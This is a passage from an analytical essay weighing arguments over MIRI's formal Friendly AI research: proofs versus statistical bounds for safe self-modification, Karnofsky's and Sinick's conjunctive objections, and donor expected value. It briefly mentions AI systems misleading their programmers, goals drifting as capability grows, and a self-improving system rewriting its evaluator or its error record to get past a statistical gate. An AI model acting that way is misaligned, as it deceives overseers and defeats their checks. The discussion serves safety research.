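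Soares's other correction was that MIRI could foresee many of the failures it wanted to prevent. An AI might satisfy its instructions in an extreme way that nobody wanted. Its goal might match its designers' intentions while it is weak and stop matching them as it becomes more capable. It might also gain by misleading its programmers. When Dewey asked which research topic addressed which failure, Soares replied that topics and failures seldom match up one to one. For example, any AI that reasons about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, so understanding logical uncertainty should make it easier to see what the AI is doing and to deal with many failures at once.

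That makes the argument more plausible but also harder to test, because there is no particular failure whose prevention would confirm it. Yudkowsky did offer a test of progress in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He said the paper would be worth writing if it only led a reader to list five important properties that its agents lack. AIXI had been useful in the same way, because critics could say exactly what was wrong with it. By this standard, the later theorems about AIXI's failures are a success in understanding an ideal agent, but someone still has to connect them to a system that people might build.

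Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of the main critics of this argument, thinks too many such steps separate an inexact theory from a safer AI. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, points out that safety work on machine learning also clears up confusion, so even someone who accepts the goal might pursue it differently.

Muehlhauser looked for precedents for such a long chain of insights. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which Richard Hamilton began to attack with a new method in 1982. Grigori Perelman used that method to prove it about twenty years later. But Muehlhauser noted that the conjecture was a well-defined problem from the start, while keeping an AI's goals stable is not. Fallenstein offered psychology as a precedent, where researchers began by training rats to press levers for food and later recorded which neurons were active when the rats did so. She still thought MIRI's approach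 was unusual and risky, but she favoured it because waiting until people knew how advanced AI would work might leave too little time.

### What the chess argument supports

Yudkowsky uses chess to argue for clearing up confusion first. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is simple to describe. A program lists every position that can arise, marks each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, and then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. All other positions are draws.

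Deep Blue could not search every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and estimated the value of the positions it reached. The recipe for perfect play defines the values that Deep Blue was estimating. In 2013 nobody had such a recipe for an AI that reasons with probabilities and modifies itself. Yudkowsky did not think the limits of real computers excused ignoring the easier problem of how to design such an AI with unlimited computing power.

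One weakness of the comparison is that the rules of chess define winning, so anyone can check the recipe against them, but there are no agreed rules for what makes a self-modification good. Researchers could therefore find an elegant recipe for the wrong thing.

A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that evolution had produced humans who do not seem to stumble over Löb's theorem, and asked why AI developers would not get past it in the ordinary course of their work. A defender of the research, whose views were "somewhat less extreme" than Yudkowsky's, replied that one could have made the same objection to mathematical logic, since people could already reason before anyone formalised it. The defender granted that people might build powerful AI without a good theory of how it behaves. Even people who had never heard of proof or probability might have built neural networks by trial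 and error, but they would have been much worse at predicting what a very powerful network would do.

That claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's, since he thought that building the practical machine without the recipe would be "entirely hopeless". The weaker claim is also a better argument for safety research, because it holds even though people can build very capable systems they do not understand.

### Building one safe agent, or predicting any agent

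The other two arguments require what Rice and Manheim call a precise theory, one reliable enough to build further theory on. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, which can be useful where it applies but is too loose to build on. In economics, a precise theory would explain the behaviour of markets in terms of individual preferences, and then explain inflation and recessions in terms of the behaviour of markets.

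To build one safe agent, people need a theory that lets them understand and predict how at least one advanced AI will act. If they want to predict agents in general, the theory must cover every advanced AI, including systems that someone else trained by methods nobody understands.

The plan to build one safe agent would succeed if it produced an AI at least as capable as a human. Its builders would have to be able to follow its reasoning, and a security-minded person would have to be able to be confident that it was safe. This would require a precise theory of rationality, which the builders could use in a practical system before someone else built advanced AI in another way. Demski has said he expects people to be able to build agents "from the ground up" at some point, though he did not say he was working towards this.

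Critics reject both conditions. Shah expects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise, and Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy. Dewey objects that even a precise theory might take too much computing power to use. These objections have little force against Demski's own reason for doing the research, which is to become less confused. Some of the disagreement arises because critics are answering an argument that most of MIRI's researchers did not rely on.

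Nobody at MIRI seems to have relied on predicting arbitrary agents either, although Dewey can be read as criticising that plan. The plan's main supporter is John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of large collections of particles. The laws of quantum mechanics already determine that behaviour in principle, but physicists could predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. A similar theory of agents might let people predict roughly what a trained AI would do when its billions of internal numbers are too complicated to follow.

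This would be more useful than a design for one safe agent, because it would not depend on AI companies adopting that design. It also requires much more of the theory. Wentworth thinks it would be reason enough to make this research the top priority, though not the only possible reason.

### A billion rewrites

Because small independent risks add up over many rewrites, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein wanted something as demanding as proof. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that modifies itself a billion times. With a small risk *p* at each of *N* rewrites, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*). For a billion rewrites, this gives:

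| Risk at each rewrite | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.995 per cent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.5 per cent |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 per cent |

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein said that a risk of failure below 1 in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. Ordinary testing cannot easily show that a risk is so small. To be 95 per cent confident of it, testers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the situations that matter. Fallenstein argued that a change made early in an AI's development has to keep working after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, which nobody can simulate beforehand.

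The only way she knew to become confident enough was a computer-checked formal proof. She expected an AI to prove how its own code behaves on an ideal computer, not to prove things about the whole world. It would then use probability and error correction to allow for accidents such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor. It might prove only modest things about some of its parts, such as that its image-processing program always finishes within a certain number of steps.

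Fallenstein expected an AI to prove theorems about all its parts. This surprised Muehlhauser, because formal verification takes a lot of human labour and works poorly on large systems. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be more capable than people and would not tire of the work, and that designers could give them mathematical intuitions that are easy to turn into proofs. The case for relying on proof depends on this forecast.

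The argument also assumes that failures are independent when the AI uses other methods. Suppose one method checks every rewrite, and the only danger is a flaw in the method itself. If the chance of such a flaw is 1 per cent, the total risk is 1 per cent, however many rewrites there are. With proof, the risk doesn't grow with each rewrite because every step rests on the same axioms, but the same might be true of other ways of checking.

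Fallenstein and Muehlhauser both thought an AI could change itself more deeply than people change over their lives. This was their answer to the objection that people change a great deal without any proofs and usually remain decent. Muehlhauser had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific view of the world, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's basic learning algorithms stayed the same. Fallenstein observed that people may gain or lose a commitment to the environment, but they do not come to believe that all everyday tools morally ought to be triangular. A mind with a new architecture might adopt values as strange as that. Humans are therefore a poor precedent for safe self-modification this deep, but this does not show that an AI would need to make a billion deep changes.

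### Risks that shrink

Sinick replied to Yudkowsky that the risk need not be the same at every rewrite. If it is 0.01 at the first rewrite, 0.001 at the second, 0.0001 at the third and so on, the total risk cannot exceed about 1.1 per cent, even if the rewrites go on forever. Adding the risks gives an upper limit whether or not the failures are independent.

The risk has to shrink quickly from one rewrite to the next. Suppose failures are independent. If the risk at rewrite number *n* is 0.01/*n*, the chance of at least one failure over a billion rewrites is about 19 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the rewrites continue. If the risk is 0.01/*n*², that chance never exceeds 1.7 per cent.

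Another participant asked why the risks would fall at all. They might fall if people or simpler AIs used long periods between rewrites to solve many of the AI's problems for it, but this participant found that implausible. Someone in the thread replied with an analogy to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then became much more likely to keep growing. An AI's goals might likewise become more stable over time.

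The analogy gives no reason to expect a tenfold improvement at each step. In Sinick's series, the risk at the tenth rewrite is already 1 in 100 billion, the level Fallenstein asked for. Sinick's arithmetic is correct and shows that an AI can tolerate a few risky changes at the start, but the AI still needs extraordinary confidence in nearly all the others.

### A bound without proofs

Steinhardt suggested a statistical tool instead of mathematical logic. Fallenstein worked out in the thread what he might mean. Let *Q* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the condition of the AI, chosen so that a catastrophe happens exactly when *Q* reaches 0, after which it stays there. The AI makes a change only if the expected value of *Q* afterwards is at least its present value. A quantity that never falls on average in this way is called a submartingale. The bound takes three lines:

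1. After *n* changes, the expected value of *Q*ₙ is at least the starting value, *Q*₀.
2. *Q*ₙ is 0 if there has been a catastrophe and at most 1 if there has not, so its expected value is at most the chance that there has been no catastrophe.
3. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore at least *Q*₀, however large *n* is.

If *Q* starts at 0.99, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 per cent over any number of changes. This limit holds even if the failures aren't independent and individual changes are risky.

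In effect, the rule limits the total risk the AI can take. When *Q* is 0.99, the AI may accept a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe only if avoiding the catastrophe would raise *Q* to about 0.995 on average. If *Q* does rise to 0.995, the AI can accept only about another 0.5 per cent. If *Q* reaches 1, it can take no more risks. The total stays small for much the same reason as in Sinick's series.

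Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since everyone already wanted an AI with a good chance of never failing, and the condition on *Q* does not show how to build one. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can matter a great deal if it suggests new approaches. For example, an AI could take a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. *Q* would then have to combine the danger to humanity with what the AI knows about the world and about what people want. Another participant asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since a test may stop being valid when circumstances change.

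Fallenstein was right that nobody had said how to measure *Q*, but proof has a similar gap. Before an AI can prove that a rewrite preserves its goals, someone has to define goal preservation in a formal language, and a proof that uses the wrong definition gives no protection. The derivation does show that keeping the total risk small does not by itself require proofs.

### Tests instead of proofs

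Software now exists that uses both ideas. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that lets a self-improving system keep a proposed change only if a statistical test shows that the change raises the system's average score on a fixed objective. The name refers to Schmidhuber's earlier program, which relied on proofs instead.

The allowed chance of wrongly accepting a change shrinks with each attempt, as in Sinick's reply. To keep the total from exceeding 5 per cent, attempt *k* is allowed a chance of 5/(*k*(*k* + 1)) per cent, which is 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, about 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. One form of the test keeps a running measure of the evidence that starts at 1 and does not rise on average if the change is useless, which makes it the mirror image of Steinhardt's quantity. If the change is useless, the chance that the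 measure ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, so the gate can accept the first change if its measure reaches 40.

High confidence requires surprisingly few comparisons. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and a change improves the average by 0.01. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple version of the test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting the change at the first attempt. At the billionth attempt, the allowed error is about 5 in 100 billion billion, but 1.34 million comparisons are enough.

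This does not contradict the earlier figure of 300 billion trials, because an average is much easier to estimate than the risk of a rare disaster. A change that raises the average score by 0.01 but causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses will almost certainly pass testing. Fallenstein's argument was about such failures, particularly those that appear only in conditions nobody can reproduce.

Programs often accept changes by mistake, even in simple cases. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 40-round runs of a program that adjusts its settings for numerical calculations. When the program kept every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs at one accuracy setting.

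A more permissive standard is to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested this on AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools without retraining the underlying model. The agents answered questions and wrote programs. When they kept every change that raised their test score, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted changes were inferior. With the paper's statistical gate, the average was 2.78 per cent. That is a large improvement if a bad change lowers the score by a few points that later changes can recover. But about 28 of every thousand accepted changes would still be bad, which is far too many if one could be fatal.

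The guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines* also depends on protecting the gate from the system, which must not be able to rewrite the evaluator, get around the rules for using test data, or alter the record of how much of its allowed error it has already used. Changing any of these requires a separate argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an agent could approve a successor that would take over the judging. A protected gate avoids this question because the gate continues to do the judging.

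## Multiplying the premises

Formal Friendly AI research can prevent a catastrophe only if several things go right. Someone has to finish the theory in time, it has to fit the AI that people build, and the builders have to use it. Even if each condition is fairly likely, the chance that all of them hold may be small. This is called the conjunctive objection, because in logic a conjunction is true only if all its parts are.

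### The premises Karnofsky doubted

Karnofsky made the objection in 2012, when he called the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". Across his critique he questioned at least eight premises:

- AI far more capable than people arrives soon enough to matter, and before some other disaster.
- It arrives in a sudden jump. Specialised programs already beat people at some tasks, and the list of such tasks could simply keep growing.
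- Those programs do not make the theory obsolete first, either by helping people prepare for advanced AI or by changing the world past recognition.
- Giving an AI good goals is a separate problem from making it intelligent.
- The AI acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, instead of only giving advice.
- It is powerful enough to defeat humanity, and would rather attack than negotiate.
- Its builders use the theory. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released such an AI in a race for power would ignore it.
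- The theory is right.

He illustrated his doubt about separate goals with Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. As far as he knew, its programmers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If "intelligent" in practice means "does what its programmers think is good", people may solve much of the problem of goals while making AI work at all.

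Karnofsky thought some of the eight premises were weaker than others. If he had doubted only those about timing, power and hostility, he would have found the scenario likely enough to deserve investment. He was much more sceptical about the rest, and put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 per cent. Even if the institute had built a hugely powerful AI with a formal argument for its safety, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, he would have put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent.

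If the second figure holds when the theory is relevant, the chance that the theory is both relevant and successful is below 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Karnofsky did not multiply the figures himself. He said his objections were not a tight case against the institute, because he found its arguments too vague to allow one.

### One model in ten billion

Sinick expressed a more extreme doubt in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He thought there were so many unrelated models of what AI might be like that work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. In his view, anyone defending the work on Löb's theorem would have to show that its model was not just one of, say, 10¹⁰ models with similar chances of describing real AI.

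If it were, the chance that the work applied would be 1 in 10 billion. Suppose the work would certainly prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people alive if its model were the right one. It would then save 0.8 of a life on average.

Sinick gave two examples of other models, comparing a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy and to a chess program that adjusts its rules for judging positions according to which ones tend to win games. He thought the tiling paper was like a study of how to keep China's output from ever falling. Such a study might help someone build a safe AI, but he saw no particular reason to expect that it would.

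Karnofsky's objection combines several doubtful premises, while Sinick's needs only one, if it is doubtful enough. Sinick also anticipated the reply that if there were so many models, humanity would be doomed anyway, so people might as well assume there were few. He answered that researchers could wait until they had a better idea of what advanced AI would look like, and then work on making that kind safe. Yudkowsky said he would never have used that reply. He instead disputed the claim that the work was so unlikely to be relevant.

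### The premises as a product

It is easier to see where people disagree if the premises are written as a product. The research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by

P(M) × P(A | M) × P(U | M, A) × P(N | M, A, U) × R × s

where the upright line means "given", and the letters mean:

- M: the theory matures before people build advanced AI.
- A: it applies to the AI they build.
- U: the developers use it.
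- N: nothing else would have solved the problem.
- R: the chance of a catastrophe in that situation without the theory.
- s: the share of that risk that the theory removes.

Sinick's figure of 1 in 10 billion is an estimate of P(A | M). N already accounts for other people's solutions, so also lowering R to allow for them counts them twice.

In an invented example, one person sets all six numbers to 0.5 without thinking about how they are related. Another estimates each one assuming that everything above it in the table is true.

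| | Unrelated guesses | Given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| The theory matures in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It applies | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Developers use it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Nothing else would have solved the problem | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe without the theory | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 1.6 per cent | 18 per cent |

The second result is more than eleven times the first. Some of the higher numbers are easy to justify. If mathematicians finished the theory, that would be some evidence that good reasoning has a simple structure, which would make the theory more likely to apply. Developers are also more likely to use a theory that is finished and fits their system.

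A donor's money changes only some of these numbers. If another million dollars raised the theory's chance of maturing from 0.50 to 0.51 and changed nothing else, the product in the right-hand column would rise from 18.1 to 18.5 per cent. The donor should compare that gain, not the whole 18 per cent, with what the money could do elsewhere.

The research might also help in more than one way. Developers might use the theory directly, or it might clear up confusion for people who make AI safe by other methods. Suppose each route has a 10 per cent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If they always work or fail together, it is 10 per cent. Both would probably fail if the mathematicians had misunderstood what matters about agents, so the chance would probably be below 19 per cent.

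Conditioning can lower an estimate as well as raise it. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a participant who was almost certainly Shulman (replies address him as Carl) gave a reason to expect it to lower the fourth number in the table. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, then a few hundred AIs that were not much more capable than people but ran 1,200 times as fast should be able to solve it in less than a month. A large part of the AI research community could also solve it much faster than a small group, if it came to see the danger. So if MIRI's mathematicians succeeded, other people would probably have succeeded too. Wei Dai replied that an AI might be very good at technical problems and still be unable to solve the philosophical problems that he thought had to be solved to build a Friendly AI. If Shulman's argument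 lowered the fourth number from 0.8 to 0.3, the product would fall from 18 to 7 per cent.

### Whether ideas carry over

Yudkowsky replied to Sinick that research isn't like guessing a password, where every guess but one is worthless. If it were, sixty years of work on AI should have achieved nothing, since there had always been a huge number of possible models. Every new program is unique, but programmers don't start from nothing each time, because they can reuse the ideas behind earlier programs. He even saw promise in the comparison with an economy. If someone showed how an economy could build another one with the same underlying prices for things people value for their own sake, he would find that an interesting new angle on how an AI could preserve its goals.

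If ideas do carry over between designs, an idea's chance of being relevant depends on the share of likely designs it covers, not on the number of possible designs. Even if there were ten billion possible AIs, all equally likely, an idea that applied to a tenth of them would have a 10 per cent chance of being relevant.

Sinick's own example of bridges supports this. He said that the first bridge engineers faced trillions of combinations of materials and features, but could rule out a great many at once by finding that some material was too weak for any bridge. They found this out by experiment, and he expected people to develop advanced AI in the same way. He thought general relativity was one of the few successful theories that people had developed without many experiments. So he accepted that a single discovery can apply to many designs, but doubted that anyone could make such discoveries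 about advanced AI before there was something like it to experiment on.

The figure of ten billion was therefore a poor guide to the odds, but Yudkowsky's reply does not provide a better one. The history of AI shows that some ideas carry over, but not how many. Yudkowsky agreed that the typical machine learning paper brings nobody closer to general AI, but said it was enough if a tiny fraction did. That is a good defence of a field that publishes thousands of papers a year, but MIRI published only a few, so a much larger fraction of its papers had to succeed.

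Steinhardt, whose opinion Sinick had apparently relied on, did not share the extreme view. He found MIRI's model of advanced AI mostly reasonable, though he thought it separated self-modification too sharply from ordinary learning. He also thought people would have to solve most of the problems MIRI was working on before they could build any advanced AI, friendly or not, and expected them to do so as a side effect of more fundamental work. His views imply a fairly high A and a low N in the formula. Evidence that the theory applies would therefore answer Sinick's scepticism about the research but not Steinhardt's.

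### A broader mission

Muehlhauser had replied to Karnofsky in 2012 by arguing that the institute's mission depended on fewer assumptions all being true than it appeared to. He said its research team did not have to guess how people would build AI thirty years later, or depend on AI improving very suddenly. The team would be experts on how mathematical objects affect the things humans value, and part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant. Since any AI is a mathematical object, he argued, they would be useful whether the AI acted by itself or only gave advice.

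He then gave a shorter case for the work. Machines will eventually do most tasks, but they may not do them in ways people like. People can improve the odds, and they should start now, because the problems may take a long time to solve and advanced AI may not be far off.

This argument has fewer premises, and they are easier to believe, but it supports a much wider range of work than formal mathematics. Muehlhauser's list of possible actions included finding ways to limit AI systems and helping their developers coordinate. Someone could accept every step of the argument and give all their money to work on coordination. The case for formal mathematics would still need the premises that Muehlhauser removed.

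Karnofsky replied that a broader mission needs broader evidence. He thought the institute might be trying to build a Friendly AI itself, to develop a theory that others could use, or to do whatever would reduce the risk. Donors can judge a group that promises a particular theory fairly easily, by comparing it with others working on the same thing and seeing whether it delivers. They have much less to check when a group promises to do whatever helps, so they need to be very confident in its people. Muehlhauser had pointed to the institute's essays on rationality, its conference, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

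The broader claim need not be worth more to a donor, as an invented example shows. If a particular theory has a 5 per cent chance of being relevant and the team has a 60 per cent chance of producing it, the chance of success is 3 per cent. It is also 3 per cent if the broad mission has a 50 per cent chance of being relevant and the team has a 6 per cent chance of finding something useful to do about it.

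Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard for the broad mission, and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. This was a fair challenge because the value of waiting depends on which organisations later appear. But from 2013 MIRI concentrated on technical research, so Muehlhauser's broad defence applied to less and less of the work its donors funded.

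### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a later essay, Yudkowsky described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, a way of making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. To judge a late stage properly, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already got through the earlier ones, which would make his chances look much better. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept his original opinion of Trump. He thought people find it hard to adjust enough to an event they have only imagined, even when they know they should.

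He also thought that people overlook other routes to the same result and prefer middling probabilities. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80 per cent will put a ten-stage event at about 11 per cent at most, and a twenty-stage event at about 1 per cent. The stages of a ten-stage event must average about 99 per cent each for the event to come out at 90 per cent. A motivated sceptic will therefore be tempted to list more stages, since each one lowers the estimate.

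The blogger jefftk (2016) quoted and answered these points in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, because Yudkowsky had used one of his estimates as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. jefftk had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that later technology could revive people preserved at very low temperatures after death. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and had said so in a footnote. He knew of other routes to revival but found them too unlikely to matter, and put one of them at under 0.1 per cent. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that an early version had too many categories for "other", which added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure.

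He defended the general method by pointing to businesses that estimate how many people will get through each step of a process, such as a sale. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the final number directly. It also makes people think about each step, which helps them avoid being too optimistic. The comparison is limited because a business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, and nobody can make such measurements for the steps between a theorem and a safe AI.

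People can at least check that their numbers are consistent. In jefftk's example, someone gives a 50 per cent chance each to a war, a war with Russia and a war with China. These numbers are consistent only if there will be a war with both countries or with neither. Someone estimating the value of the research could likewise directly estimate the chance that it applies and developers use it, then check whether the result matches the product of the separate estimates.

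The preference for middling numbers also affects arguments that AI is dangerous. If someone lists ten independent ways that an AI could go wrong and gives each a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 89 per cent, and a longer list would bring it closer to certainty. A long list of reasons why everyone else's work might fail therefore warrants as much caution as a long list of reasons why MIRI's might.

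The essay is good advice about how to multiply probabilities, but it does not answer the main critics of the research. Karnofsky did not get his 90 per cent by multiplying stages, and Sinick's estimate depended on a single premise. Yudkowsky's points would apply to someone who gave each of Karnofsky's eight premises a chance of one half and concluded that the research has a 0.4 per cent chance of mattering. Several of those premises are related, and the research could help even if some were false. For example, Muehlhauser argued that it could help without a sudden jump.

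### Averages and typical cases

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates points out another way that multiplying probabilities misleads people. When someone is unsure about each probability, any one of them could be low, which would make the product low. People who use only their best guess for each one miss this.

Suppose that four conditions have to hold, and that each condition's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each probability averages 0.5, so if the four are independent, their product averages 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. But the median product is only 0.8 per cent. About two thirds of the average comes from the one case in sixteen where all four probabilities are 0.9 and the product is 66 per cent.

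Expected value depends on the average, so a donor who had to decide immediately should use 6.25 per cent. But the example also gives a reason to fund a little research before a large programme. If early work could show whether even one of the numbers was low, donors could stop if it was, and otherwise continue with better odds.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey's 2017 assessment is the most careful attempt by a critic to put numbers on the premises. He gave a probability of about 25 per cent, with a question mark, that the formal work would apply to advanced AI. He also considered that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it. From these he estimated a 20 per cent or so probability that, if people had done relatively little other safety research, the work would significantly help them build safe AI around the time they could first build any advanced AI.

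He then put the chance that the other research was more promising at about 75 per cent, again with a question mark, mainly because of the idea of training AI to learn from humans. This lowered his probability that the formal work would be very helpful to around 10 per cent, which he thought was the right figure to use for decisions.

Dewey cannot have got this figure just by multiplying, since a quarter of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. One explanation is that work can be useful even if it is less promising than the alternative. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that an AI trained to learn from humans would not be reliable without parts of the formal work, such as a theory of logical uncertainty.

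Both figures are conditional on the formal work reaching a high level of maturity. Dewey did not estimate the first number in the product, the chance that the work reaches that level in time. If that chance were one in three, his 10 per cent would become about 3 per cent. The reduction in risk would be smaller still, because "significantly help" is a weaker result than removing the danger. Dewey's 10 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that MIRI prevents a catastrophe.

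The other figures are still very far apart. Dewey's 25 per cent for applicability is 2.5 billion times the figure in Sinick's example. Dewey did not go very low because he respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to put as little as 1 per cent on their views being closer to the truth than his. This kind of humility sets a minimum for the estimate. Suppose someone finds Sinick's argument convincing but gives Yudkowsky a 1 per cent chance of being right about how ideas carry over, and suppose the theory applies to a fifth of likely designs if he is right. The chance that it applies is then at least 0.2 per cent, which is 20 million times Sinick's figure. To keep a probability of 1 in 10 billion, a person has to be almost certain that the argument for it is correct.

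### When a small chance is enough

Some participants in the 2013 thread about MIRI's chances wrote as though MIRI deserved money only if it had a "medium" probability of success. A participant the others called Carl, who may have been Shulman, thought this was the wrong test for a charity that works on existential risk. Most malaria vaccine laboratories will not invent a vaccine, and most political activists will not decide an election, but their work can still be worthwhile. The world's yearly output was then about $80 trillion, so a 10 per cent chance of saving the world would be worth trillions of dollars.

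He compared this with spending on other dangers. People had already spent tens of billions of dollars on nuclear and biological risks. They had also spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was only about 1 in 100 million.

Suppose that $100 million removed the entire asteroid risk for a century, a reduction of about 1 in a million. Each million dollars would then buy a reduction of 1 in 100 million. A million dollars of research that reduced the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000 would be a thousand times better value. By this standard, even the pessimistic column in the invented table would easily justify a multimillion-dollar programme.

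The comparison shows that a 1 or 2 per cent chance of success is no reason to dismiss the research. It is less useful for choosing between the research and other ways to make AI safer, which may compare just as well with asteroid tracking. The probabilities also rest on different evidence, since astronomers can count asteroids and study old craters. Shulman thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk, but by less than 10 percentage points, and he did not use the comparison to claim that MIRI was likely to succeed.

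Yudkowsky told Sinick that he vehemently rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by large stakes in real life, and he did not want to defend the research that way. This puzzled a participant in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, who thought MIRI's chances were low and could not see why anyone should donate without that multiplication. Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea how to estimate such a probability. He would look for the best way to attack the hardest part of the problem, and keep working on it so that he would notice opportunities nobody could have predicted. Donors could compare the options by how plausibly each led to a good outcome, without putting a number on any of them.

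That is a reasonable way for a researcher to choose what to work on. It can also be enough for a donor who has already decided to fund AI safety, but not for one who is also considering global health, or who might invest the money and give it away later. One participant told Yudkowsky that the people he was asking for money had other opportunities, and that they needed some estimate of his chances of success to compare them.

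Yudkowsky's refusal does avoid the problem posed by Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep making it bigger until the expected value of paying exceeds that of keeping the money. Anyone who always maximizes expected value will then hand over the money, and will do the same for any other stranger who promises enough. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's supporters were arguing for donations in the same way.

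Whether the objection applies depends on which estimate one believes. At 1 in 10 billion, the research would be worth funding only if the stakes were enormous, for example if one counted the trillions of people who might live in the future. Such a small estimate is also very sensitive to possible harms. If the research had a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 12 million chance of causing one, perhaps by helping someone build dangerous AI sooner, the net benefit would be only 1 in 60 million. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to be sure which is larger.

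Dewey's 10 per cent is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, even after a large reduction for the chance that the work never matures. A single donor's effect may still be tiny. If a $50 million programme has a 3 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, a $1,000 donation adds, on average, about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of preventing it. Donating on those odds is no more a Pascal's mugging than volunteering in a political campaign. In both cases the whole effort has a realistic chance of success, and the individual's chance is small only because many people share the work.

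## Does the theory fit the AI that is being built?

Dewey gave the formal work about a 25 per cent chance of applying to advanced AI, and Sinick gave it almost none. When they wrote, nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. The most capable systems are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that automatic training has adjusted. Critics expected the theory to be least useful for systems like these. But they also pursue goals over many steps, run in many copies and help to build their successors, and the theory is about agents in those situations.

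### Sinick's guess and Yudkowsky's answer

In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky asked Sinick for a concrete example of a different kind of AI. Because humans were essentially the only known case of general intelligence, Sinick expected the first general AI to resemble a human internally, with many interacting specialised modules and no mathematically defined utility function. He did not expect it to have human values and thought its values might drift dangerously. But the ways of keeping a person's goals stable seemed to him completely different from anything MIRI's research was likely to produce.

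Yudkowsky replied that some of the first attempts at flying machines had feathers and beaks and did not work very well. He thought the phrase "interacting specialised modules" mostly described what a design was not, and he wanted Sinick to read a standard AI textbook before they went further. Sinick answered that his guess was only one of many weak arguments and that he was not very confident in it.

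Sinick was right that developers would not write a utility function into the leading systems, but he was wrong about the modules, since a single network can translate, write programs and hold a conversation. Earlier in the exchange, while trying to work out what Sinick meant, Yudkowsky had considered whether Sinick thought a Friendly AI would have nothing to do with decision theory or utility functions. He supposed that someone might believe this after reading popular books about "the wonderful chaos of neural networks", and he called the idea "visibly stupid". He was discussing what a Friendly AI would need, not what companies would build, so the success of neural networks does not refute him. But it does mean that a theory of agents with explicit utility functions does not directly describe the strongest AI.

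Another participant thought it very likely that the results on self-reference were either necessary for any AI or useless for any AI. People have since built very capable systems without them. If the participant was right, the results now look useless for building AI, unless training finds something equivalent by itself. The participant also thought the results could help people understand what they were getting into, and the results could do that even if engineers don't need them.

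### The precedent of AIXI

Hutter proposed AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, in 2000, so engineers have had a long time to find a use for it. It works like this:

1. The agent considers every environment that satisfies certain technical conditions. It gives each one a starting weight of about 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment.
2. To predict its next observation, it averages the predictions of all the environments according to their weights.
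3. After the observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what happened, and rescales the weights.
4. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less.

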